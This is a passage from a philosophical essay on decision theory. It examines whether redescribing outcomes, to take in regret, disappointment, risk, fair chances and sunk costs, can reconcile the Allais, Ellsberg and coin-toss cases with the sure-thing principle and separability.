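Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge that Loomes and Sugden can recover Allais's choices, and attribute this to the special assumption of independent draws. They describe the theory as giving up the sure-thing principle, but it may be more accurate to say that the principle no longer applies. With independent draws, a state of the world is a pair of tickets, one for each lottery, and C and D both pay nothing in only about 80% of cases. Changing one shared outcome therefore cannot turn the first pair of lotteries into the second. The agent instead violates the corresponding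 axiom about probabilities, under which mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion should leave the preference between them unchanged. Independent draws are not an odd assumption, since Allais's original problem listed only prizes and probabilities.

Other theories of regret compare the options state by state, and with a shared ticket they all fail to produce the usual choices. Baccelli and Mongin work through minimax regret, a cautious rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 0.2 for A and C, and 1 for B and D, so the rule picks A over B and C over D. It satisfies the sure-thing principle because the 89 tickets on which the options agree produce no regret in either pair. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) replaces the worst case with an average. Bell starts from an idea very close to the redescription,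 that expected utility theory may only appear to fail because money alone does not describe an outcome well enough. According to Baccelli and Mongin, however, Bell's theory also satisfies the sure-thing principle, so it can't produce the usual choices from the shared tickets.

### Disappointment, and the dilemma

Disappointment uses a different comparison. A person regrets an outcome because another option would have done better, and she is disappointed by it because her own option could have done better. Baccelli and Mongin use a simplified version of a theory that Bell published in 1988. If a lottery pays E on average, a prize x in it is worth

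u(x) − d(E − x),

where d grows with the shortfall. In millions of dollars, the average payoff is 1 for A, 1.39 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.5 for D. B's loser therefore falls 1.39 short of the average, and D's loser only 0.5. This gives the contrast between nothing with disappointment and nothing with less of it a basis in the lotteries themselves.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the theory reproduces Allais's choices, but their derivation contains a slip. They assume a very cautious agent who judges each lottery by its worst result. In both C and D, the worst result is winning nothing, but the shortfall is larger in D, so this agent should choose C.

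For some choices of d, the conclusion does hold for an agent who averages over the tickets. Suppose d is the square root of the shortfall divided by 40, with no disappointment when there is no shortfall. Then A is worth 1 and B about 0.996, while C is worth about 0.103 and D about 0.104, so she chooses A over B and D over C.

The unlucky ticket hardly matters in this calculation. Disappointment lowers B's value by 0.0142, and about 0.0139 of that comes from the 89 tickets that pay a million, because a million is less than B's average. So disappointment, applied evenly to all shortfalls, can explain the choices even though the isolated chance of nothing, which was supposed to explain them, contributes little. One can restore that chance's role by assuming that shortfalls of up to half a million cause no disappointment, but then the penalty for B's unlucky ticket must again exceed 1.

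Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, combine regret and disappointment in one formula and require it to fit the Allais pattern. They find that the correction to utility must have a positive second derivative for regret and a negative one for disappointment. So even an observer who is sure that the agent has these feelings must also get the shape of each correction right.

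Baccelli and Mongin argue that neither regret nor disappointment, once worked out as a theory, reconciles Allais's choices with the sure-thing principle. A theory of regret compares options state by state, so it keeps the principle but doesn't yield the choices, whereas a theory of disappointment yields the choices but breaks the principle because it compares outcomes across states. They recommend judging every redescription by the theory it develops into, and they think the redescription of Allais's outcomes fails.

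Independent draws aside, the dilemma's treatment of regret seems right. Its treatment of disappointment depends on what counts as an outcome. In Bell's theory, outcomes are sums of money and disappointment affects how they are valued, so the sure-thing principle applies and fails. A defender of redescription can include the shortfall in the outcome. The 89 tickets then pay "a million, as expected" in A and "a million, 0.39 below average" in B, so A and B share no outcome. The agent maximises expected utility over these richer outcomes, and the principle doesn't constrain the choice. Mongin and Baccelli think it more natural to leave outcomes as they are and let feelings affect their value, which is certainly more practical. But the two approaches seem to differ only in where they record the disappointment. Either way, an even-handed account of disappointment yields Allais's choices only where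 the principle doesn't constrain them.

### Risk as part of the outcome

An agent might dislike risk itself, whatever she feels afterwards. Baccelli and Mongin mention Paul Weirich, who argues that the description of a lottery's outcomes should include the lottery's risk. A crude version of this fits Allais's choices. Suppose that taking any gamble lowers the agent's utility by c, whichever ticket comes up. B is then worth 1.01 − c, so she prefers A if c is above 0.01. C and D both lose c, so she still prefers D. This penalty is tiny compared with the regret penalty because it falls on all hundred tickets of B instead of one. The version is crude because it penalises a one-in-a-billion chance of losing as much as an even chance.

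Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory makes the agent's attitude depend on the size of the risk, and does so without touching the outcomes. Order the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. The value of an act is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pⱼ is the probability of doing at least as well as uⱼ. The agent starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, she gives more weight to what happens when things go badly.

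With r(p) = p^1.5 and the utilities used so far, A is worth 1 and B about 0.991, while C is worth about 0.0365 and D about 0.0379. A therefore ranks above B, and D above C, which matches the usual Allais choices with money as the only outcome. With r(p) = p², C is worth slightly more than D (0.0121 against 0.0120), so the theory permits the usual choices but doesn't guarantee them.

More detailed outcomes can also be a problem for Buchak's theory. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that the theory applies only in the so-called grand world, where the description of the problem includes everything that matters to the agent. Even the certain million is then a gamble, because its owner might fall ill or lose it. They argue that the usual choices are hard to derive from the theory in that setting.

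Richard Pettigrew has argued that only expected utility maximisers are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak illustrates one of his arguments with two bets on a coin, one on heads and one on tails. Each bet pays 100 in utility if it wins and nothing if it loses, and declining to bet gives 50. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while Rhoda, a risk-averse agent with r(p) = p², values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors of the two valuations add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda, so Rhoda's estimates are certain to be worse. Buchak replies that worse estimates need not lead to worse choices, since the argument doesn't show that Rhoda picks an act when another would be better in every state. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If the absolute errors are added instead, the total is 100 for both agents.

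Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can describe people like Rhoda if each outcome includes the act that led to it, and he doesn't conclude that they choose irrationally. Buchak had argued in an earlier book that no such description could work. If outcomes are as detailed as possible and nothing limits the utilities, an observer can attribute any beliefs at all to the agent. For example, the walker in the Lake District thinks rain has a probability of ½, but an observer can say she puts it at 9/10 if he also multiplies her utilities for rain by 5/9 and those for dry weather by 5. Taking the waterproof and leaving it each still have an expected utility of 12.5. If the theorist instead limits the descriptions enough to prevent this, Buchak thought, no consistent set of utilities would be left.

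In Buchak's example of the inconsistency, an outcome's new utility is its contribution to the value of the act divided by its probability. Two outcomes, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, both have an original utility of 5, so either can come first in the ordering from worst to best. In one of her cases, their new utilities are 6 and 4.5 if the likelier one comes first, and 5 and 6.5 if it comes second. Pettigrew's solution is to pool tied outcomes before dividing, which gives both a new utility of 5.5. Buchak accepts that this answers her objection.

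She then raises another, which also applies to Allais's lottery B. The table gives Pettigrew's new utilities for that lottery, with r(p) = p^1.5. The last two columns repeat the calculation after subtracting 1 from every original utility, which moves the zero point of the scale but changes none of the agent's preferences between acts.

| Outcome in B | Utility | New utility | Utility minus 1 | New utility |
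| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.50 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 million | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Both sets of new utilities give the right preferences between lotteries, but the first ranks winning five million in B below winning one million in B, and the second ranks it above. Buchak is prepared to accept an odd ranking, since an outcome described this way includes its probability and its place in the act. The disagreement between the two sets is more serious, because if there is any fact about which of these outcomes the agent prefers, the new utilities can't be tracking it.

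Pettigrew could answer that utilities only summarise preferences between acts, and that nobody needs to rank "five million, won in B" against "one million, won in B". The mathematics would still work, but he would be giving up the usual reason for making outcomes more detailed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees no reason to treat material goods as the default description of an outcome, which he thinks should specify everything that matters to the agent. The crude penalty c meets that standard, because someone who dislikes gambling can say she would rather have a million without having gambled for it. She cannot agree or disagree with Pettigrew's numbers in the same way.

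## Writing past chances and fairness into outcomes

The crude penalty for risk lowered the value of every result of a gamble, but gambling can also make a result better. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than picking one of them. Someone who cares about this may want the outcome's description to include the fact that both people had a chance, even though that chance is over by the time one of them gets the thing.

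### One treat and two children

The standard example comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If Abigail wins and Benjamin asks for another toss, the mother refuses because he has had his chance.

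If outcomes record only who gets the treat, her preference for tossing violates the sure-thing principle:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss | Abigail | Benjamin |
| Abigail outright | Abigail | Abigail |
| Benjamin outright | Benjamin | Benjamin |
| Toss with the sides swapped | Benjamin | Abigail |

She prefers the toss to "Abigail outright". These two options agree on heads, so replacing Abigail with Benjamin on heads in both should not change her preference. The replacement turns the toss into "Benjamin outright" and "Abigail outright" into the swapped toss. She should therefore prefer "Benjamin outright" to the swapped toss, but she prefers the swapped toss.

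No choice of utilities for the two outcomes makes an even chance strictly best. If Abigail gets the treat with probability p and Benjamin gets it otherwise, the expected utility is p · u(Abigail) + (1 − p) · u(Benjamin). This is the same for every p if the two utilities are equal, and highest at p = 0 or p = 1 if they differ.

The economist Peter Diamond had described a similar case in 1967, in which a public official must give a good to one of two people. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that Diamond used it against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to either person outright. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the two examples and shows that even very weak ideas of fairness in chances conflict with the independence axiom, the version of the sure-thing principle that applies to probabilities.

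### Risk that someone has already borne

The mother's refusal to toss again raises a separate problem. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother can give her the treat, toss again or give it to Benjamin. She had the same three options before the toss and preferred to toss. If she considered only what could still happen, she would want another toss after every result and would never hand over the treat. If she could toss only a limited number of times, only the last toss would count.

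Machina replies that the earlier risk still matters to such an agent. As Lotito quotes him, she treats a risk she has run as consumed, or "borne", "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". When she chooses later, she puts each remaining option back into the original lottery, including the branches that chance has ruled out, and applies her original preferences to the whole lottery.

Suppose the mother values an allocation at p(1 − p), where p is Abigail's chance of the treat. This is highest at an even chance. After Abigail wins the toss, the options compare as follows:

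| Option | Abigail's chance, counting the first toss | Value | Abigail's chance, ignoring it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it to Abigail | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 0.19 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Give it to Benjamin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she counts the first toss, she gives the treat to Abigail, but if she ignores it, she tosses again. With coarse outcomes, then, she violates subtree separability, because she would toss if she faced the same three options without the earlier toss. She keeps dynamic consistency, since she does what she planned, and reduction, since she values the plan as an even lottery. According to Lotito, Machina's agent is substantially the same as McClennen's resolute planner. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) also attribute resolute choice to Machina, and use it to show that someone who cares about fair procedures can carry out her plans without binding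 herself in advance.

The mother's case is harder for defenders of separability than the Allais choices. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, propose a weaker condition that allows for disappointment or elation on the way to a choice. If an agent's best prospect at the start of a tree is available again later, and all her later options were also available at the start, then that prospect must still be among her best choices. She can't be disappointed or elated in this case, because she has lost nothing she wanted and gained no new options.

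McClennen's gambler can satisfy this condition because he could not get $2,400 for certain at the start. The mother can't satisfy it. Under it, she should be willing to toss again, since an even chance was her best prospect before the toss and is still available. Gul and Lantto set her case aside as one about equity and indivisible prizes, which may matter less to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. This reasonably limits their subject, but it doesn't explain what, if anything, she is doing wrong.

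### Counting the toss as part of the outcome

The rival diagnosis is that the mother breaks no condition, because winning the treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it as a favour. Suppose she assigns a utility of 11 to a treat won in a fair toss and 10 to one she hands out by choice. The toss then has an expected utility of 11, while giving the treat to either child outright has a utility of 10. The sure-thing principle doesn't rule out her preference for the toss, because tossing the coin and giving Abigail the treat outright no longer share an outcome on heads.

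The description "won in a fair toss" is not detailed enough. A second toss would also be fair, so tossing again would also be worth 11, and the mother would have no reason to refuse Benjamin. The description must also include whether she kept to the first result.

Even a complete history may not be enough to capture fairness. Another mother might toss a coin but intend to give Abigail the treat however it lands. If it lands heads, her history is identical to the fair mother's, yet Benjamin never had a chance. The two mothers differ only in what they would have done on tails, so the outcome must include that as well, just as in Perea's quarrel it had to include what Barbara would have done.

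Verbeek argues that descriptions like these are incompatible with consequentialism, by which he means the combined view that only what an agent values should determine her choices and that choice is forward-looking. The mother seems to violate one part or the other. If she doesn't value the fairness of the earlier toss, it shouldn't affect her choice now, and if she does value it, she is looking back.

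Redescription is supposed to let her value the toss without looking back, by making it part of the outcome of handing over the treat. But she can't now make it true that there was a toss. In a later essay, *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek describes the forward-looking requirement as a demand that any continuation of a plan also be acceptable as a new plan starting at that point. A new plan that starts after the toss doesn't include it, so giving the treat to Abigail under that plan is favouritism.

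Verbeek doesn't conclude that the mother is irrational. He thinks both ideas are at the heart of consequentialism, but that together they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, and that no requirement of rationality may do that. This is a large concession, because consequentialism looks like the least that rationality could ask of someone who wants the best outcomes, as Verbeek himself points out. (One of his targets is the philosopher John Broome, who would allow outcomes to differ when the difference could justify a preference.)

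This position avoids the charge of triviality because people can violate a principle that excludes fairness. The case for excluding regret and disappointment seems weaker. An agent may feel either one later, so even someone who cares only about the future has a reason to avoid them.

Although fairness isn't a feeling, it may depend partly on what is still undecided. An official about to present a medal can't change who won the race, but she can still decide whether the winner gets the medal. Similarly, the mother can still decide whether the winner of the toss gets the treat. So a forward-looking agent can care about fairness if "forward-looking" only means caring about what is still open. The stricter demand in *Justifying Rational Choice*, that the agent treat every choice point as a fresh start, does exclude fairness.

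### A toss that costs something

Bradley and Stefánsson defend a preference for fair tosses by suggesting that a chance of getting any good can be valuable in itself, and that each further increase in the chance is worth less than the one before. A half chance is then worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a chance c is worth √c, for example, giving each of two people a half chance has a total value of 2 · √½, or about 1.41, while giving one of them the good for certain has a value of 1.

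They test this idea on a case with three people, R, B and G. The decision maker can give a good to R outright, or toss a coin between B and G. The toss reduces the good by a small amount ε:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair | R gets 1 | R gets 1 |
| Fair | B gets 1 − ε | G gets 1 − ε |

She cares equally about all three people, so whichever way the coin lands, she prefers R getting 1 to someone else getting less. Unfair is therefore better in every state, so a principle called state dominance requires her to choose it. But Fair spreads the chances more evenly. With the square-root values, Fair is worth about 1.41 · (1 − ε), which is more than 1 if ε is below about 0.29.

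Fair is still an odd name for an option that gives R no chance. A three-way toss would be fairer, but she can't choose one. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that someone who prefers a toss in Diamond's two-person case needn't prefer Fair here. They claim only that the same concern could motivate both preferences.

The trouble comes when she can change her mind after the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads. She can give B the reduced good, as planned, or give R the whole of it. The toss has apparently already given both a fair chance, and R would get more than B would, so a naive decision maker gives the good to R. A sophisticated one predicts this and skips the toss. If reduction also holds, she must choose Unfair in the one-off problem too, and her concern for fair chances never affects what she does.

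Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coin tosses to treat each other fairly all the time. They answer that the toss benefits both B and G by giving each a chance, and that part of the benefit doesn't depend on who wins. Giving the good to R afterwards would "relinquish or destroy these benefits". Keeping to the result is therefore best after the toss, and a sophisticated decision maker can predict that she will do it. They count this as an instance of what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

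The decision maker's later choice seems to help determine whether the toss was fair, rather than destroy a benefit that B and G had already had. If they really had even chances before the toss, giving the good to R afterwards can't change that. But Bradley and Stefánsson define a chance as an objective probability, and the probability that B would get the good depended on what the decision maker would do after heads. If she was always going to give it to R, neither B nor G ever had a chance. Similarly, in the medal example, the official's decision determines whether the race decided who got the medal.

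### The second toss

The same account gives Bradley and Stefánsson an answer to Benjamin. Suppose the mother would have given him the treat on tails but tosses again on heads. His overall chance is then

½ + ½ · ½ = ¾,

and Abigail's is only ¼. The second toss looks fair when considered alone, but it makes the whole procedure unfair to Abigail.

This answer depends on her tossing again only when Abigail wins. If she would toss again after either result, each child still has an even chance overall, and the first toss makes no difference. The calculation can't explain why that would wrong Abigail. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention Ittay Nissan-Rozen's explanation that once Abigail has won, the treat is hers and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it. That explanation covers this case, and they consider it compatible with the first.

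### Ellsberg's urn

Bradley and Stefánsson also use the value of chances to explain another violation of the sure-thing principle, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. The agent bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". In each pair, the two bets have the same result if the ball is green, so the sure-thing principle doesn't allow both preferences.

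Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown chances, explains these preferences. The chance of red is known to be 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of "black or green" is known to be 2/3, while the chance of "red or green" could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

In the sequential version, the agent first finds out whether the ball is green. If it isn't, she chooses between red and black. The news changes which chances she knows:

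| Bet | Chance at the start | Chance once green is ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Black or green | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or green | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

Once green is ruled out, choosing between the last two bets is the same as choosing between the first two. Suppose she then prefers red. She will carry out a plan to bet on red alone. But if the bets also pay on green, she will plan at the start to bet on black, then switch to red once green is ruled out.

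Bradley and Stefánsson defended the original plan in the case of the coin toss, but here they think she should bet on red in both versions and plan accordingly. In their view, carrying out the original plan preserves no lasting benefit in this case. If she sticks to black because it was once part of a bet with a known chance, she is ignoring that her information has changed.

Bradley and Stefánsson give up reduction. The agent prefers "black or green" to "red or green" as a one-off bet, but plans for "red or green" when she knows she will learn whether green was drawn before choosing. Following Hill, they argue that these are different problems, because only in the second will she receive information that affects the ambiguity. She may even prefer to bet before hearing the news, since she can have the known 2/3 chance only if she commits first. They accept that people who value chances this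 way will sometimes avoid information, and they think treating this as evidence of irrationality begs the question.

Bradley and Stefánsson reach the same verdict about the Allais choices. An agent who wants to avoid risk or future regret can do so by taking the certain money after surviving the first draw, whatever the losing tickets would have paid. She should therefore plan to take it, even if she would prefer the gamble in a one-off choice. Machina would let her plan to gamble and then carry out that plan, because he counts the risk she ran in the first draw. Bradley and Stefánsson count a past risk only if the agent's reason for caring about chances still applies after the risk is over.

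The value of chances alone may not distinguish the urn from the coin toss. If having had an even chance is good for B and G, having had a known 2/3 chance may be good for the bettor. She never has that chance if she will switch to red, just as B and G never have theirs if the decision maker will favour R. The more important difference seems to be that B and G could complain of unfair treatment, whereas someone who changes her own bet wrongs nobody. This would fit Nissan-Rozen's explanation, which appeals to Abigail's right to the treat.

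### Does the choice of model matter?

Bradley and Stefánsson offer two ways of modelling the three-person case and don't insist on either:

| | Outcomes record only who gets how much | Outcomes also record the chances each person had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice after the toss | keep to the result | keep to the result |
| State dominance | fails | holds |
| Subtree separability | fails | holds, at least formally |
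| Reduction | holds | holds only if the one-off problem has the same new outcomes |

In the second model, the decision maker looks ahead to an outcome in which B and G have had even chances. This satisfies separability because a decision maker who faces R and B with no earlier toss can't reach that outcome, so there is no matching choice to compare. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that it may still violate the philosophical idea behind the condition.

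The same act is best under both models, but they differ about when the benefit arises. Bradley and Stefánsson say that in the coarse model the decision maker acts on a benefit from the past, while in the rich model keeping to the result of the toss allows the benefit to be realised. If the chance that B and G had depends on what she does after the toss, the rich model is more accurate. Its outcomes then include something she can still affect, as well as a record of what has already happened.

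The choice of model also changes what a critic must show to call the decision maker irrational, though relabelling outcomes doesn't settle what she wants. In the coarse model, the critic can say that she violates separability, but then has to show that rationality requires separability. In the rich model, the critic has to show that chances can't matter for their own sake. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if an agent's attitudes to prospects help define what she wants, arguments that she does badly by her own standards in sequential choice can't show that she is irrational.

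Experiments can provide some evidence about that. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide lottery tickets between two equally deserving households. Household A already had ten red tickets, and the subject allocated ten blue ones. One of the twenty tickets would win a prize. Most commonly, subjects gave B all the blue tickets, which made the overall chances equal, and then split the blue tickets evenly after learning that the winning ticket was blue. At that point B had in effect won, so these subjects did what Machina's mother refuses to do. Their revision raises A's overall chance to 75 percent, the same as Benjamin's.

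There are at least two ways to describe these subjects. They may want equal overall chances and fail to stick to their plan, or they may consistently follow a rule of treating people equally at each stage. Subjects who want equal overall chances should be glad to give up the opportunity to revise, while those who follow the rule should want to keep it. About 40 percent strictly preferred commitment and about 30 percent strictly preferred flexibility, which seems to favour the first description. But a disproportionate share of those most likely to revise their choices wanted to keep the option, and a preference for commitment was most common among those least likely to revise. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many who chose commitment just wanted to avoid answering twice.

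The researchers also asked subjects to write down in advance what should happen if a blue ticket won. Many gave B all the blue tickets at first and left instructions to split them evenly later. Someone who wanted equal overall chances would not do this. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule. If so, these subjects carried out their plans, and an observer who called them inconsistent would have described the outcomes incorrectly.

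## Past plans and sunk costs as things an agent may value

When a mother keeps to the result of a toss, she honors a commitment to someone else, because Abigail can complain if the treat she won goes to her brother. Most plans give nobody grounds for such a complaint. If someone buys a ticket and then stays at home, only she bears the loss, and economists advise her to ignore the money she spent. Many people can't ignore it, and some philosophers think they don't need to try.

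### An evening already paid for

Sunk costs are costs an agent can no longer recover, and she honours them when she lets them influence what she does next. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives the example of someone who buys a $100 opera ticket two weeks ahead but would rather stay home when the night comes. Suppose this person, Clara, now values going at $10 and an evening at home at $40.

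| | She bought the ticket | She found the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the opera | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 |
| Stays at home | 40 − 100 = −60 | 40 |

Staying at home is better by 30 in both columns. The $100 lowers the value of both options equally, so it does not affect the comparison, just as a state in which both options have the same outcome does not under the sure-thing principle. If Clara would stay home with a ticket she had found but goes because she paid for this one, she gives up a better evening and gets no money back.

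The subtraction is decisive only if "at home" is the same outcome in both columns. Suppose Clara minds wasting a ticket she paid for as much as losing another $50. Staying at home with the bought ticket is then worth −110, so she should go. Her preference is now history-dependent, meaning it varies with how she reached the choice. Doody notes that honouring sunk costs appears to violate subtree separability. But it needn't violate expected utility theory.

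Kauppinen (2020) agrees in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, with the example of someone who has a $120 concert ticket and a free ticket to see a better band on the same night. This person can coherently prefer the better band and also prefer "the worse band, using my ticket" to "the better band, wasting my ticket". Kauppinen still thinks using the $120 ticket is irrational, and concludes that decision theory can't explain why without some account of what is worth preferring.

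People do behave as if waste itself were bad. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that theatregoers who had paid more for a season subscription attended more plays over the next six months. They attribute such behaviour to a desire not to appear wasteful. But a fixed penalty for waste would predict pressure to avoid it even in cases where people feel none. Doody describes a camper who rents an expensive raincoat for a trip that turns out sunny and feels no pressure to wear it. In another of his cases, a clerk giving change hands over an opera ticket instead of a $100 bill. The customer has lost $100, just as Clara has, but would feel no pressure to go to the opera.

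### Ordinary reasons to carry on

Many reasons for sticking to a plan don't require the past to be part of the outcome. Suppose someone buys a run-down house for $60,000, intending to renovate it for $40,000 and sell it. The market then falls, so the house will sell for $80,000 renovated or $30,000 as it is. Renovating would leave her with $40,000 after paying for the work, $10,000 more than selling at once, so she should renovate even though the whole project now loses money. Her purchase matters to this choice only because she now owns the house. Similarly, Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, imagines standing in a supermarket queue with a tube of toothpaste that costs five cents more than a better brand, when it may not be worth going back. New information that favours the plan also bears on what is still ahead.

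A plan's purpose can also remain a good reason for following it. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes Joe, who has resolved to eat healthily and faces a slice of cake in a cafeteria. Joe's plan has authority over him because it serves his health, to which he is stably committed.

Reputation is another forward-looking reason to honour sunk costs. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that someone can convince a doubtful friend that she will come to a concert by showing him her ticket, if he knows that she honours sunk costs. She can also have a reputation with herself. In Nozick's *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), a person adopts a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" so that each snack stands for all of them. Suppose a snack within reach gives her 5 units of pleasure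 and does 4 units of harm to her health. A snack far in the future would do the same harm, but its pleasure is worth only 3 to her now. Eating the first snack gains her 1. If it also committed her to ten later snacks, she would lose 1 on each, for a total of −9.

Nozick acknowledges that eating one snack doesn't commit her to the others. But it removes a barrier and may discourage her, which makes later lapses more likely. In this example, the effect outweighs the pleasure if it raises the chance of each later snack by more than ten percentage points. If the effect is smaller, the principle can restrain her only if this snack symbolises the others in a way that matters to her.

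In his later book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick counts symbolic utility separately from an act's expected utility, partly because what an act symbolises can depend on which other acts were available. According to Wikipedia's summary of the book, he also thinks that keeping commitments to ourselves adds to our self-esteem and helps define who we are. What the snack means depends on the principle she adopted earlier, so these reasons are no longer about later snacks.

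Nozick also describes a use for sunk costs. Someone who knows he will feel lethargic on the night of a play can buy tickets early, so that his reluctance to waste them will get him to go. This is sensible, but it works only if he already minds waste. Doody reports a criticism by David Steele along these lines, that the benefits of having a tendency are not reasons to act on it. On the night itself, Clara gains nothing from her tendency to go out rather than waste tickets, unless staying in would weaken it.

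Kauppinen's thought experiments include a pill that makes people forget the relevant part of the past. If Clara knew that everyone, including her, would forget the ticket by morning, she could ignore her reputation and any later guilt. The pill separates four kinds of reason:

| Reason to carry on | Does it survive the pill? | Does it need the past in the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching costs, or new information | yes | no |
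| Reputation and trust in oneself | no | no |
| Making earlier efforts count | yes | yes |
| Having decided | yes | yes |

### Making earlier efforts count

Later writers on this question usually start from Kelly (2004), *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*. Later events can change the significance of what happened, even though nobody can change what happened. Kauppinen illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even a perfect chronicler could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) applies the idea to sacrifice. If others have sacrificed a great deal for a valuable goal, one might prefer that they did not do so in vain.

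According to Doody, the desire Kelly has in mind is that past sacrifices help bring about the good for which people made them. This reason therefore applies only when the good is still attainable and the sacrifices would contribute to it. Continuing to fight an unwinnable war, for example, would not redeem the deaths of those already killed. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), the philosopher Brian Weatherson associates the fallacy with the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Kelly's argument doesn't seem to justify the team's decision, since more poor games could not make the salary money well spent.

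Kauppinen counts a cost as sunk when nothing the agent can still do would make a noteworthy difference to the value of the past investment. She should ignore such costs. The cost of the concert ticket is sunk in this sense because buying it was barely an effort towards anything. But he also imagines a biologist, Kathy, who has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's animal feed. If she takes a job with the company, she will have to give up her advocacy, and its effects will soon be undone. Kauppinen thinks that, even leaving morality aside, she has a reason to refuse the job that someone without her history would lack.

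He explains such cases with two principles. An action is better for the agent if it contributes to reaching her aims, and success or failure matters more if she has worked hard and skilfully. The second principle can cause trouble when success is uncertain. Suppose each attempt at something costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that success is worth 50 in itself. An attempt is then worth only 5, so nobody should make one. But suppose success is also worth an extra amount equal to everything spent on earlier attempts, S. Another attempt is worthwhile if

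0.1 · (50 + S) > 10,

or whenever S is above 50. An overconfident person who has already spent 60 should therefore try again, and since every failure raises S, she has a stronger reason to continue each time she fails. Kauppinen isn't committed to these numbers, and a cap on how much past effort can add would avoid the problem. Without a cap, however, valuing past effort recommends just the kind of escalation that the economists warn about.

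Philosophers also disagree about whether redemption must serve the original aim. Jerry, a lawyer in another of Kauppinen's examples, once nearly ruined his life through addiction. He now has two equally good job offers, one of which involves helping young people with similar problems. His old aim was to get drunk, so helping them doesn't fulfil it. Kauppinen thinks it still redeems those years, and sides with Gilbert Harman, who observed that people adopt new ends that give significance to what they have been doing. Dale Dorsey's rival account requires that the later choice benefit the earlier self's projects.

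The broader view seems right about Jerry, but it makes redemption easier to claim, because an inventive person can find a new goal for almost any past to serve. Jerry's choice is convincing partly because the jobs are otherwise equal, so he gives up nothing by choosing the one that makes use of his past.

### Hiding a mistake

A wish to complete things can't explain all the ways people respond to sunk costs. Doody cites experiments by Chip Heath in which people abandoned projects because of what they had already spent. In a case like the house above, people tend to sell at once, even though finishing the renovation would leave them better off.

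Doody proposes a different motive, the wish to hide what he calls diachronic misfortune. An agent suffers it when her choices lead to an outcome that is worse, by her own lights, than one she could have reached by choosing differently. If Clara stays in, she has clearly suffered it, because she could have been at home and still had the $100. If she goes, others can believe that she wanted to see the opera all along, and perhaps she can too. The camper can't hide his mistake by wearing the raincoat, since anyone can see that it isn't raining. The owner of the house may make her loss less obvious by selling early.

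On this account, Clara wants only to be able to plausibly deny that things went wrong, not for her life to make a good story in general. Eyster's *Rationalising the past* models a similar motive, the desire to act now in a way that makes an earlier choice look right. One of his illustrations is Richard Thaler's example of a family who drive 60 miles in a snowstorm to a basketball game because they paid $40 for the tickets. Doody's account implies that the pressure to go should vanish if the storm is so bad that nobody could believe they wanted to go.

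This makes the account testable, but it is less clear whether the motive justifies the behaviour. Doody argues that people came to want such deniability for its own sake because it made them attractive partners in cooperation, much as they came to like sweet things because sugar contains energy. It isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener, even though it provides no energy. This explains why the desire exists and why it may be useful, but Doody also suggests that it may work best when people are unaware of it, because it is hard to fool oneself knowingly. Clara would then find it awkward to cite the desire to defend herself, whereas the polite guest can readily say why she left the largest slice.

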